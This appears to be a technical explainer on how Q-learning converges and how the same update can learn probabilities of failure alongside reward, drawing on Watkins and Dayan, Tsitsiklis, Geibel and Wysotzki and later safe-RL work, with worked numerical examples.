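# Learning Risk Alongside Reward with Q-learning Updates

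## How does Q-learning work, and why does it converge?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and observing the results. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in his 1989 doctoral thesis, is one of its oldest and simplest methods. The agent keeps a table with an estimate, for each action in each situation, of how much reward the action will bring in the long run. After every step, it moves one of these estimates a little towards what it has just observed. The agent can use much the same rule to learn a table of danger estimates, such as the chance that an action eventually leads to a failure. Whether the estimates converge to the right values depends on a few mathematical properties of the rule, which researchers worked out for ordinary reward in the early 1990s.

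### The model and the update

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model made up of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. In state s the agent takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). This probability depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

The standard way to add up rewards that arrive over many steps is to multiply a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This keeps the total finite even when the process never ends. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

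The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected total discounted reward from taking that action and then following a given policy. Q-learning aims to learn the Q-values of an optimal policy, one that does as well as possible from every state. Watkins and Dayan (1992) point out in *Q-Learning* that the optimal Q-values are unique even when several policies are optimal. An agent that has these values can act optimally without a model of the world by following the greedy policy, which takes the action with the largest Q-value in each state.

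At the start the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the average rewards. It has single experiences: it was in s, took a, received r and landed in s′. Q-learning turns each of them into a correction of one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

Here b runs over the actions available in s′, and α is the step size, a number between 0 and 1. The first two terms in the brackets form the target, a new estimate of the entry based on this one experience. The whole bracket is the temporal-difference (TD) error, the target minus the current estimate.

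Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, the highest entry in the next state is 5 and the step size is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, so the TD error is 5.5 − 2 = 3.5. The update adds 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35 to the estimate, which becomes 2.35. The rest of the table does not change.

The 5 in that calculation is an estimate from the same table, and early in learning it is probably wrong. Q-learning uses guesses to correct other guesses, so its convergence needs a proof. The target also uses the value of the best action in the next state, whichever action the agent takes there. An agent can therefore behave erratically in order to explore and still learn the values of the best policy.

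### Three parts of the update

An agent that did know the probabilities could replace the single experience with an exact calculation. Write R(s, a) for the average reward. The Bellman operator T takes one table of estimates Q and produces the next by looking one step ahead:

(TQ)(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q(s′, b)

with the sum running over all next states s′. The optimal table is the one that T leaves unchanged, its fixed point. Q-learning is a noisy, one-entry-at-a-time version of applying T over and over.

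The operator takes the maximum over actions, averages over outcomes using their probabilities, and sums over time by adding the present reward to the discounted value of what comes later.

Risk can enter through any of these. A designer can restrict the maximum to actions below some limit of danger. The designer can also replace the average over next states with a more cautious summary, such as the worst outcome or the mean of the worst few. The sum over time can be replaced too, because for some purposes what matters is the closest a trajectory ever came to a failure, and adding up the distances would be meaningless. Alternatively, the designer can keep all three parts and feed the update a cost instead of a reward. The entry is then a risk Q-value, the probability of failure or the expected cost after taking a given action in a given state.

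These changes are not equally harmless. To see why, one has to know which properties of the three parts the ordinary proof relies on.

### Why the operator is a contraction

Take two arbitrary tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and let d be the largest difference between them in any entry. Apply T to both. For any state and action the rewards R(s, a) are the same and cancel, which leaves

|(TQ₁)(s, a) − (TQ₂)(s, a)| ≤ γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) |max_b Q₁(s′, b) − max_b Q₂(s′, b)| ≤ γ d

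The last step uses two facts. If no entry in a list changes by more than d, the maximum of the list cannot change by more than d. An average of numbers that are all at most d is also at most d. Multiplying by γ then reduces this bound to γd.

An operator that shrinks the largest difference between any two tables by a fixed factor γ below 1 is a contraction. It has exactly one fixed point. Two fixed points a distance d apart would satisfy d ≤ γd, which forces d to be zero. Repeated application also drives any starting table towards the fixed point at a steady rate. With γ = 0.9, 22 rounds cut the largest error to under a tenth of its initial value.

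The shrinking in this argument comes entirely from the discount factor. The maximum and the average never enlarge the largest difference, but they need not shrink it. An operator with this weaker property is called a non-expansion. The probability of failure requires γ = 1, and the argument above then proves only that T is a non-expansion, so the shrinking has to come from something else.

### From exact rounds to noisy single steps

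Q-learning applies T only approximately. Each update uses one random next state and changes one entry, and the order of the updates depends on where the agent goes.

Watkins and Dayan gave the first full proof that Q-learning converges, using an imaginary card game. Each card records one experience, and the cards are stacked in order, with the initial estimates on the bottom card. To play action a in state s, the player goes down from the top of the stack to the first card that records this state and action, then tosses a biased coin whose chance of heads is the step size used on that occasion. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with only the cards below. On tails, the player throws the card away and keeps looking. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial estimate, and the game ends.

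The game is itself a decision process, and the rule of play ensures that its optimal values with n cards are exactly the values in the Q-learning table after n experiences. As the stack grows, the game's transition probabilities and average rewards approach those of the real world, so its optimal values approach the real ones too.

Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, called this a very clever argument but objected that it runs into difficulties when the assumptions are weakened. He noted that it implicitly treats the step sizes as set in advance, which rules out an agent that chooses what to try next based on what it has learnt. He looked for a proof in stochastic approximation, the theory of solving equations from noisy measurements, but found that the existing theorems did not fit. One classical method shows that a smooth measure of error, such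 as Euclidean distance, falls on average. The discounted Bellman operator is a contraction only in the largest-difference sense, and the largest difference is not smooth, so he extended the theory. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, in *Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, made a closely related extension in parallel, which also covers TD(λ), a family of methods for predicting the value of a fixed policy.

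Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, restate the general theorem in a convenient form, taken from a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis. It concerns any update of the shape

q(i) ← (1 − α) q(i) + α [ (Hq)(i) + w ]

where q is a table, i is the entry being changed, H is an operator on tables, and w is random noise. For Q-learning, H is the Bellman operator and w is the difference between the target that the agent happened to sample and the average target. The table converges with probability one to the unique fixed point of H under these conditions:

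- The agent updates every entry without end, and the step sizes for each entry add up to infinity.
- The squares of those step sizes have a finite sum.
- Given everything that has happened so far, the noise has mean zero, and its variance stays within a bound. The bound may grow with the square of the largest estimate in the table.
- H is a contraction in the largest-difference sense.

Together, the two demands on step sizes require the steps to shrink, but not too quickly. If the steps for one entry are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, they add up to only about 0.11, and about 89% of the initial error remains however much evidence arrives. If the steps instead stay at 0.1, the effect of the starting point fades quickly, but the estimate never settles. For example, if the target is 5.5 half the time and 1.9 half the time, the right answer is 3.7, and the estimate keeps fluctuating around it with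 a standard deviation of about 0.4.

A common choice that meets both conditions is 1/N, where N is the number of visits to that state and action, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while the sum of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, stays finite. If the entries for the next states did not change, this choice would make each estimate the plain average of all the targets seen so far.

The uncomfortable condition for risk is that the agent must update its estimates infinitely often for every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. Watkins and Dayan concede that this condition may look strong, but argue that no method could guarantee an optimal policy in a random environment with a weaker one. The agent does not have to choose actions uniformly. Shen and colleagues use the "softmax" policy, which picks actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with their estimated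 values. They prove that it visits every state infinitely often, provided that some sequence of actions leads from each state to every other with positive probability. Softmax gives even the worst-looking action a positive chance, and because the estimates stay bounded, that chance never drops below a fixed minimum.

The noise condition is easier to satisfy. The sampled target depends on the next state, which is drawn from the true probabilities, so the target's errors cancel on average. The target's spread depends on the size of the numbers in the table, so the bound on its variance must be allowed to grow with them. Tsitsiklis also allows the agent to use its whole history to choose which entry to update, as long as the choice does not depend on future noise.

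His proof for the contraction case runs roughly as follows. A preliminary theorem shows that the table stays bounded. Suppose that, after some point, every entry is within a distance D of its correct value. Because the operator is a contraction, every average target is then within γD of the correct value. The step sizes add up to infinity, so each entry's old error eventually fades and the entry moves to where the targets are. The accumulated noise also dies away, because the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum. After long enough, every entry is within a distance only slightly above γD, and the argument repeats with that smaller distance. The proof doesn't depend on the order in which the agent visited the states.

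All this holds for a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may fail to converge with other representations, the most important of which are neural networks.

### What can take the place of the maximum

The contraction argument used only one property of the maximum, that it is a non-expansion. An operator that turns a list of action values f into a single number is a non-expansion if, for any two lists f and g, its results differ by no more than the largest difference between f(a) and g(a) for any action a. *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model* (Littman and Szepesvári, 1996) builds a general theory on this property. In its generalised MDPs, one operator summarises the values of the available actions, another summarises the values of the possible next states, and either can differ from the usual maximum and average.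 If both operators are non-expansions and the discount factor is below 1, the same argument shows that the combined Bellman operator is a contraction.

The maximum, minimum, median, mean and midpoint all qualify, as do fixed weighted averages of them. The mode does not, because a tiny change in one entry can make a quite different value the most frequent. The Boltzmann average, which weights each action value by its softmax probability, also fails. For two actions with values 0 and 2 and weights proportional to e raised to the value, the average is about 1.76. Raising the 2 to 3 brings the average to about 2.86, so a change of 1 in the input changes the output by about 1.10. An agent can safely use softmax to choose which action to try, as Shen and colleagues do while keeping the maximum in the target, but the convergence guarantee no longer holds if softmax is used inside the target.

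Several familiar problems turn out to be members of the family.

| Problem | Summary over actions | Summary over next states |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | maximum | average |
| Value of a fixed policy | average under that policy | average |
| Two-player game with alternating turns | maximum on the agent's turns, minimum on the opponent's | average |
| Agent that must keep exploring | best of the permitted random policies | average |
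| Worst-case planning | maximum | minimum over all possible next states |

Each row with a discount factor below 1 has a well-defined solution, but the conditions for learning it from single experiences differ between the two operators. Littman and Szepesvári prove that, under the usual conditions on step sizes and noise, Q-learning converges when the summary over next states is the ordinary average and the summary over actions is any non-expansion that does not depend on the rewards or the transition probabilities.

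The average is special because the value of one sampled next state is an unbiased estimate of it. Say two next states, worth 5 and 1, are equally likely. Sampled values average out at 3, which is right for the ordinary MDP but wrong for worst-case planning, where the answer should be 1. Replacing the average with another summary of the next states' values therefore takes a new learning rule as well as a new operator. One alternative is to estimate the transition probabilities and compute the summary from them. Littman and Szepesvári show that this converges for worst-case planning if the estimates eventually identify which next states are possible. Szepesvári and Littman (1999) later applied a theorem of the same kind to risk-sensitive learning, among other cases, in the journal article *A Unified Analysis of Value-Function-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The theorem reduces the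 convergence of a method that updates entries in an irregular order to that of a simpler method that updates them all together.

The generalised model does not change the sum over time, so it does not cover Bellman operators that replace this sum, such as one that tracks the closest approach to failure.

The theorem's requirement that the summary over actions not depend on rewards or transitions matters a great deal for safety. If a designer gives the agent a fixed list of permitted actions for each state, the maximum over that shorter list is still a non-expansion, and the theorem applies. But if the agent permits whichever actions its own risk table currently rates as safe, the list depends on the transition probabilities through estimates that are still changing. A small change in one risk estimate can then remove the best action from the list, and the maximum may fall a long way.

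### Two tables at two speeds

When one learned quantity depends on another, researchers often update them at different speeds, a method called two timescales. Both sets of step sizes satisfy the usual conditions, but the ratio of the slow steps to the fast ones goes to zero. For example, with steps of 1/n^0.6 and 1/n, after 100,000 updates the fast step is 0.001 and the slow one is 0.00001, a hundredth of it. In the long run, the slow estimate hardly moves in the time the fast one takes to settle, so researchers can analyse the fast estimate as if the slow one were constant, and the slow estimate as if the fast one had already reached its limit. The proof has to show that the fast estimate converges for every fixed value of the slow one, that its limit varies smoothly with that value, and that the slow estimate converges when the fast estimate is replaced by its limit. In safe reinforcement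 learning, the slow quantity is often a penalty weight on risk, which rises while the agent exceeds its risk limit and falls while the agent is below it.

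## How can the probability of failure be learned with the same update?

Q-learning estimates expected totals, so an agent can use it to learn a probability only if that probability can be written as an expected total. In *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, Geibel (2001) considered decision processes with fatal states, such as a crash, and defined the risk of a policy as the probability of entering one. Researchers had mostly used "risk" to mean the variance of the total reward, but variance can be high even when nothing is dangerous, as in a game that pays 0 or 100 on a coin toss.

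### Writing a probability as a sum of costs

Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, call a state that the agent should avoid an error state. An episode normally ends when the agent reaches an error state or a harmless final state, such as a goal. They add a step that takes the agent from there into an extra absorbing state, which it can never leave. The step from an error state into the absorbing state has a cost of 1. Every other step has a cost of 0, including all later steps in the absorbing state.

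The total cost of an episode is therefore 1 if the agent entered an error state and 0 if it did not. If the agent fails with probability p, the expected total is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p. The risk is thus an ordinary value function with a cost in place of the reward. The discount factor has to be 1 so that a late failure counts as much as an early one.

The extra state ensures that the agent receives the signal of 1 only once. If the agent stayed in the error state and received a 1 at every step, the undiscounted total would grow without limit. Giving the signal when the agent leaves the error state, rather than when it enters, gives the error state itself the correct risk of 1.

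The sum equals a probability only because the episode ends at the first failure. Suppose a robot can bump into people and carry on. Under one policy, it bumps into ten people in a tenth of its episodes and nobody in the rest. Under another, it bumps into one person in every episode. Both policies average one collision per episode, but the probability of failure is 0.1 under the first and 1 under the second.

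Some failures depend on earlier events as well as the current state. For example, a submarine might have to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) handles such rules by adding a small automaton to the state, which tracks the agent's progress towards breaking the rule. Breaking it then means entering an error state, so the same construction applies.

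### The update for a fixed policy and for the safest one

Write ρ(s, a) for the risk Q-value, here a probability of failure. If the agent follows a fixed policy afterwards, the update is

ρ(s, a) ← ρ(s, a) + α [ c + ρ(s′, a′) − ρ(s, a) ]

where c is the cost of the step and a′ is the action that the policy takes in the next state s′. To learn the lowest risk that any policy can achieve after the action, the agent uses the smallest entry in the next state instead:

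ρ(s, a) ← ρ(s, a) + α [ c + min_b ρ(s′, b) − ρ(s, a) ]

A program does not need the extra absorbing state. The target is 1 if s′ is an error state, 0 if the episode ended harmlessly, and the estimate for s′ otherwise. Suppose the current estimate is 0.2 and the step size is 0.1. If the agent lands in a state whose smallest entry is 0.4, the estimate rises to 0.22. If it lands in an error state, the estimate rises to 0.28.

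The two tables can differ greatly. For a driver approaching a bend too fast, the risk is high under a policy that never brakes, but the minimum risk may still be close to 0 because braking now would avoid the crash. A designer needs the fixed-policy table to know how dangerous the present policy is. The minimum-risk table shows whether the agent could still avoid failure. Neither table depends on the reward, so the agent can learn either from the same experiences it uses to learn reward.

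### A loop that the update cannot see through

Without a discount, the operator may be only a non-expansion, and the equation for the risk may then have several solutions.

A small example has exactly this problem. In some state the agent can choose between "wait" and "go". Waiting brings it back to the same state at no cost. Going ends the episode, and half of the time it ends in failure. The minimum risk after going is 0.5, and after waiting it is 0, because an agent that waits forever never fails. But the equation for waiting is

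ρ(wait) = min(ρ(wait), ρ(go)) = min(ρ(wait), 0.5)

and every value from 0 to 0.5 satisfies it. If the entry for waiting starts at 0.3 and the entry for going is already 0.5, the target for waiting is 0.3 as well. The TD error is 0, and the entry stays at 0.3 however often the agent waits.

The mistake is harmless in this state, because 0.3 is still less than 0.5 and the greedy policy waits, but it matters in earlier states. Suppose the agent can either go to the waiting place or take a road on which it fails with probability 0.2. It compares 0.3 with 0.2 and takes the road, although the waiting place carries no risk.

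Starting with high estimates as a precaution makes things worse here. If the entry for waiting starts at 1, the first exact round lowers it to 0.5, the same as for going, and it stays there. The agent then has no reason to prefer waiting, which never fails, to going, which fails half the time.

Evaluating a fixed policy has the same problem. For a policy that always waits, the equation becomes ρ(wait) = ρ(wait), which any value of ρ(wait) satisfies.

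### Why starting at zero works

If all the entries start at 0 and the agent knows the transition probabilities, repeated rounds of exact updates lead to the right solution. After one round, each entry is the probability that the action leads straight into an error state. After n rounds, it is the lowest probability of failing within n steps that any policy can achieve after that action. The entries never decrease as n grows, and they converge to a limit no higher than the true minimum risk, because failing within n steps is never more likely than failing at some point.

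It remains to show that the limit isn't below the true minimum. Consider the policy that always takes the action with the smallest entry in the limit table. A round of updates under this policy leaves the limit table unchanged. A round also preserves order, so if one table is nowhere above another, that remains true after both are updated. A table that starts at zero is nowhere above the limit table, so it stays nowhere above it after any number of rounds. After n rounds, its entries are this policy's probabilities of failing within n steps, so the policy's probability of ever failing is no higher than the limit. No policy's probability of failing can be below the true minimum, so the limit must equal that minimum.

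The same argument shows that any other solution with entries between 0 and 1 overstates the risk. In the waiting example, 0 is the smallest solution and the correct one. A wrong solution therefore cannot make a dangerous action look safer than it is, but it can make an agent needlessly cautious or hide the difference between safe and dangerous actions.

### Conditions for learning from experience

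The theory of stochastic shortest path problems covers learning without a discount. In these problems, the agent tries to reach a final state, where costs stop, at the lowest expected total cost. Tsitsiklis proved that Q-learning converges for such problems if every policy is proper, meaning it ends the episode with probability one. He also proved convergence when some policies are improper, as long as at least one policy is proper, every improper policy has infinite expected cost from some starting state, and the estimates stay bounded.

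When every policy is proper, the end of the episode does the work of the discount factor. Let w(s, a) be the largest expected number of steps that any policy can make the episode last after action a in state s, counting the step for a itself. Measure the error in each entry as a multiple of its w. If no error is larger than D × w(s, a) before a round, then after the round the error in that entry is at most

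D × [w(s, a) − 1]

because one step has passed, and the expected number of steps remaining is at most w(s, a) − 1. Every error, measured this way, shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − 1/W, where W is the largest w in the table. If episodes last at most 100 steps on average under any policy, the factor is 0.99, the same as with a discount factor of 0.99. The estimates, however, are still undiscounted probabilities.

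Assuming that improper policies have infinite cost makes sense in route planning, where a driver who circles forever keeps burning fuel. The assumption cannot hold for failure probabilities, because an episode costs at most 1. The weaker condition can therefore hold only if there are no improper policies, and a single harmless loop violates it. Adding a small cost to every step would give endless waiting an infinite cost, but it would also change the solution. In the waiting example, the policy with the lowest cost would then be to go, which fails half the time.

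A designer can make all policies proper by putting a time limit on each episode and adding the remaining time to the state. The estimates are then probabilities of failure before the deadline. For problems that meet the shortest path conditions, Yu and Bertsekas developed alternatives to Q-learning that resemble policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating and improving a policy. They proved that the lookup-table versions converge without a discount.

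Goodall and Belardinelli needed a condition that allows harmless loops because they want the agent to stay safe forever. RECREG overrides an agent's proposed actions when it estimates that the risk is too high. To do this, it learns a backup policy with the lowest possible risk, using a variant of the minimum-risk update that discounts only after a failure. All failures then carry the same penalty no matter when they happen, and each entry is an estimate of the failure probability multiplied by a constant.

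They prove convergence with all the estimates starting at 0, assuming that, under some safe policy, the agent has a positive chance of reaching an error state after every action whose minimum risk is above 0. They describe this assumption as equivalent to having an absorbing unsafe region and at least one safe region where the agent can stay forever. Goodall and Belardinelli claim that the equation then has a unique solution between 0 and the maximum cost, but the waiting example satisfies their condition and its equation still has a range of solutions.

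The estimates converge anyway, because they start at 0. A refuge is a state from which some policy never fails, so every refuge has an action that always leads to another refuge. The entry for that action starts at 0, and its target is always 0 too, because the next refuge also has an entry of 0 and no entry is ever negative. The entry therefore stays at 0, however noisy the rest of the learning is. Outside the refuges, every policy has some chance of failing, so in a finite process the agent must eventually fail or reach a refuge. Treating refuges as final states with a risk of 0 makes every policy proper, so the theorem for proper policies applies. This argument requires a table, because in a neural network an update for one state also changes the estimates for others, and the zeros do not stay in place.

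For its model-free mode, in which the agent does not estimate transition probabilities, RECREG adds a different check that avoids loops. The agent learns a separate table for each number of steps remaining, up to a horizon H. Each table's targets come from the table with one fewer step, so no entry serves as its own target. In the waiting example, the risk of waiting with no steps left is 0, so it is also 0 with one step left, with two, and so on. The tables' starting values eventually stop mattering, but the agent has to store many more numbers.

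Using a finite horizon of H steps assumes that if the probability of ever failing reaches the permitted limit, the probability of failing within H steps does too. Goodall and Belardinelli give the example of a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop and will hit it within a bounded time. The assumption is less plausible for slow hazards. A machine that breaks down with probability 0.001 at every step is certain to break down eventually, but its chance of doing so within 30 steps is only about 3%. With a limit of 5% and a horizon of 30, the check would accept it. The designer would need a horizon of at least 52 steps to catch the problem, and may not know this in advance. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest increasing the horizon until the agent reaches the desired level of safety.

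### What a discount does to a probability

A simpler solution is to multiply the next state's estimate by a discount factor below 1, which makes the operator a contraction even if the process contains loops. With a factor of 0.99, an entry for waiting that starts at 0.3 shrinks by 1% in each exact round and approaches the correct value of 0.

Discounting by 0.99, however, has the same effect as ending the episode harmlessly with probability 0.01 before each further step. The table then contains the probability of failing before this imaginary ending, rather than the probability of failing at all. A certain failure 100 steps away counts as 0.99^100, or about 0.37. At 230 steps it counts as just under 0.1, so an agent with a risk limit of 10% would accept an action that leads to certain failure.

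Discounting can also change which of two actions has the higher estimated risk. A certain failure 200 steps away has a discounted risk of about 0.13, while a 20% chance of immediate failure has one of 0.2. An agent that minimises discounted risk would choose the certain failure, because delaying a failure lowers the estimate just as avoiding it does.

Moving the discount factor closer to 1 reduces the bias but slows the exact iteration. With 0.999, a certain failure 100 steps away counts as about 0.90 instead of 1. But the number of rounds that guarantees cutting the largest error to a tenth rises from about 230 with 0.99 to about 2,300.

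Discounting still has an advantage when the process never ends. If every action carries a small chance of failure, the undiscounted risk of every action is 1, so the table can't be used to choose between them. A discounted estimate still distinguishes a machine that breaks down every thousand steps on average from one that breaks down every ten. A finite horizon does this too, and its estimates are easier to interpret because they are actual probabilities of failure within a stated period.

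### Correcting the discount afterwards

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) keep the discount and try to correct for it. In their problem, an agent must reach a target without first entering an unsafe state. It must succeed with at least a given probability, at the lowest possible cost. In one of their examples, a warehouse vehicle must reach a loading dock without hitting a worker, while using as little battery power as possible.

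Estimating the probability of success instead of failure reverses the direction of the bias that discounting causes. In the simplest version, the value is 1 in the target, 0 in an unsafe state, and γ times the expected value of the next state everywhere else. A success after T steps counts as γ^T, so the value is never higher than the true probability of success. Pan and colleagues call this lower bound a certificate, because a value above the required probability proves that the policy meets the requirement.

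Geibel's risk is the probability of failure. This can be lower than one minus the probability of success, because the agent may stay safe but never reach its goal. For example, an agent that waits forever in a safe state has a probability of 0 of both failing and succeeding.

The certificate is too pessimistic to be very useful on long tasks. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 100 steps gets an estimate of 0.37 and fails a requirement of 0.5. Pan and colleagues therefore divide the estimate by a compensation factor, the average of γ^T over successful episodes from that state. Suppose the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and half of its successes take 50 steps and half take 150. The average of 0.99^50 and 0.99^150 is about 0.41, so the discounted estimate is 0.8 × 0.41, or about 0.33. Dividing by 0.41 gives back 0.8. Dividing by 0.99^100, based on the average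 duration of 100 steps, would give about 0.90, which is too high.

The compensation factor satisfies no Bellman equation, so the agent learns it by regression, using only successful episodes. After each one, the agent labels the state at step t with γ^(T−t) and trains a network to predict these labels.

If the network's prediction is too low, the corrected estimate is too high. In the example, predicting 0.3 instead of 0.41 would give a probability of 1.1. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the corrected estimate is no longer a certified bound, and use it to guide improvements to the policy. Their convergence theorem concerns a locally optimal policy for this approximate objective and does not guarantee that the estimates equal the true probabilities.

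They tested the correction directly on FrozenLake, a small grid game in which the agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole. They plotted the true probability of success against the discounted estimate, with and without the compensation factor, and report that the correction makes the estimate much less conservative and better calibrated. They do not quantify the remaining gap, so it is hard to say how reliable the corrected estimate is as a probability.

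Their larger experiments measure how well the agent performs, which is a different question. For these they replace the simple value with

V(x) = max{ h(x), min{ g(x), γ × expected V of the next state } }

where h is a positive constant M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere, and g is −M in the target and positive elsewhere. This operator is also a contraction, and when V is negative, −V/M is a lower bound on the probability of success. Its advantage is that g can vary from state to state, so the agent gets some guidance before it first reaches the target. With the compensation factor in both versions, the agent reached the target in 78% to 94% of episodes on four simulated control tasks, compared with 32% to 47% for the simple value after the same amount of training. Removing the factor from the new version led to more costly behaviour.

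These success rates are weak evidence about calibration. Pan and colleagues required a success probability of only 0.5, and the agent far exceeded it, partly because their training method keeps improving success even where the requirement is already met. When they varied the requirement on one of the tasks, a simulated hopping robot, the agent hardly moved at a value of 0. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, and higher values raised the cost much further for little gain.

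In principle, the same correction would work for a discounted probability of failure, dividing it by the average of γ^T over episodes that end in failure. The agent would need enough failures from each state to estimate that average. Without them, it would be left with the uncorrected estimate, which is dangerous because it understates the probability of failure.

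## What happens when reward and risk are learned together?

An agent that only minimises its probability of failure may never do anything useful. Designers usually want as much reward as possible while the probability of failure stays below a limit, so the agent needs both a reward table and a risk table. These can't be learned independently, because both must describe the same policy and the agent uses both to choose that policy. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki present a simple way to learn the two together and acknowledge where it can fail.

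### Two tables and one greedy action

Their algorithm keeps a table Q for reward and a table ρ for the probability of failure, and combines them into a score:

W(s, a) = ξ Q(s, a) − ρ(s, a)

The weight ξ is zero or positive. At zero only risk matters, and at very large values reward dominates. The greedy action is the one with the highest score. If two actions have the same score, the agent takes the one with the higher Q.

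After a step from s to s′, the agent finds the greedy action b* in s′ and uses it in both updates:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, b*) − Q(s, a) ]

ρ(s, a) ← ρ(s, a) + α [ c + ρ(s′, b*) − ρ(s, a) ]

Suppose in s′ a fast action has a Q-value of 10 and a risk of 0.3, and a slow one has a Q-value of 4 and a risk of 0.02. With a weight of 0.02 on the Q-value, the fast action scores 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the slow one scores 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. The agent therefore passes back the slow action's Q-value of 4 and risk of 0.02. If each table used its own best action instead, the agent would pass back a Q-value of 10 and a risk of 0.02, a combination that no single action has.

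The agent starts with a weight of zero and learns the policy with the lowest risk. If even this policy's risk exceeds the limit, the task is impossible as stated. Otherwise the agent raises the weight a little, resets the step size to 1 and learns again from the existing tables until the greedy policy is stable. It repeats this until the risk in one of the states the designer cares about crosses the limit.

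A simpler design would give the agent a large negative reward for failing. Geibel and Wysotzki object that the designer then doesn't know how large the resulting risk will be. But if both tables use the same discount factor, a weight of ξ leads to the same optimal policies as a penalty of 1/ξ for each failure. Raising the weight from zero therefore amounts to starting with a very large penalty and lowering it, while the risk table shows the probability of failure under each penalty.

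### Why the discount factors have to match

Suppose both tables use the same discount factor γ. Multiplying the reward target by ξ and subtracting the risk target gives

(ξr − c) + γ W(s′, b*)

Since b* has the highest score in s′, this is the ordinary Q-learning target for a reward of ξr − c. By the usual theorem, the scores converge for a fixed weight. Without a discount, convergence also requires the conditions on proper policies from the previous section.

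The theorem covers only the combined score. If one action in each state is strictly best, the greedy policy eventually stops changing, and both tables converge to that policy's values. If two actions tie, their shared score can converge while the separate reward and risk estimates of earlier states keep changing.

A designer who wants true failure probabilities must use a discount factor of 1 for risk, but often discounts reward. At the start of an episode, a reward t steps away is then weighted by γ^t, while a failure at the same step has full weight. The best plan at the start may therefore avoid a late gamble that the agent will find worth taking when it gets there, because it then discounts reward from that step instead. The best policy depends on how much time has passed, which the tables don't record.

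Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the problem with an agent that chooses between play and work every day. Play brings 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work brings 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. Always playing is worth 1.00, always working is worth 3.00, and playing today and working ever after is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today, but it faces the same choice every day, so it always plays and ends up with the worst of the three plans. Pitis also proves that if combined preferences follow the axioms of expected utility, are indifferent whenever every objective is indifferent, and stay consistent from one day to the next, they must be a weighted sum with one discount factor that every objective shares. Combining objectives with different discount factors therefore requires extra information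 in the state.

The two-table update would at least settle on constant play in the play example, but in other problems it never settles. Suppose a machine needs a repair, which gives a reward of −10 and ends the episode safely. At each step the agent can repair or wait, and waiting breaks the machine with probability 0.05. Reward has a discount factor of 0.9, risk is not discounted, and the weight on reward is 0.05, so repairing at once scores −0.5.

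While repairing is the greedy action, the entries for waiting describe a delay of one step followed by a repair. Their reward part is −10 × 0.95 × 0.9 = −8.55 and their risk is 0.05, which gives a score of about −0.478. This is higher than the −0.5 for repairing, so waiting becomes greedy, and its entries then describe longer and longer delays. After ten exact rounds, the risk of waiting has risen to 0.40 and its score has fallen to −0.506. Repairing becomes greedy again, the next round resets the risk of waiting to 0.05, and the cycle repeats. Smaller update steps can damp the swings, but neither action can stay greedy permanently, because the score for waiting moves towards −0.478 while the agent favours repairing and towards −1 while it favours waiting.

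Using the same discount factor for both tables removes the cycle, but the choice of factor determines whether the agent repairs the machine. If neither table discounts, waiting one step before the repair scores −0.525 and the agent repairs immediately. If both use a factor of 0.9, waiting forever scores about −0.34 and the agent never repairs. The machine is then certain to break, although its discounted risk is only 0.34.

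Geibel and Wysotzki suggest a compromise for such cases. The agent learns its policy with discounted risk but uses a separate, undiscounted estimate to decide when to stop raising the weight. In the repair problem, this estimate would show the risk of 1 and rule out the weight of 0.05. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) instead raises the discount factor of its safety table towards 1, more slowly than the reward and safety tables learn.

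Geibel and Wysotzki conjecture that their algorithm still converges when reward is discounted and risk is not, though possibly to a suboptimal policy, if the process can never return to a state it has left. They give no proof, but a natural argument supports the conjecture. Actions that end the episode have targets that don't depend on other estimates, so their estimates settle first. The states just before them then have stable targets, and so on back to the start. The argument needs a strictly best action in each state, because noise can keep reversing the order of two tied actions. Even then the policy can be suboptimal, because the algorithm weighs reward against risk in each state as if discounting began there. The conjecture doesn't cover the repair problem, where waiting leads back to the same state.

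### Results on a grid and a tank

Geibel and Wysotzki tested the risky combination of a 0.9 reward discount and undiscounted risk on a 6 by 6 grid. Error states fill the left column and the bottom row. One goal is next to the error states and another is in the opposite corner. Reaching either goal gives a reward of 1. Each move goes in a wrong direction with probability 0.21. The experiment required the risk to stay below 0.13 from every non-error state.

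The policy with the lowest risk met the limit in every state and had a mean value of 0.442. The policy with the highest value reached 0.46 but exceeded the limit in two states. The algorithm stopped at a weight of 0.64, with an intermediate policy that also met the limit. The estimates settled despite the mismatched discounts, which Geibel and Wysotzki attribute to the shrinking step size. Learning with discounted risk produced the same policy. This is a mild test, since ignoring risk would have raised the value by only about 4%.

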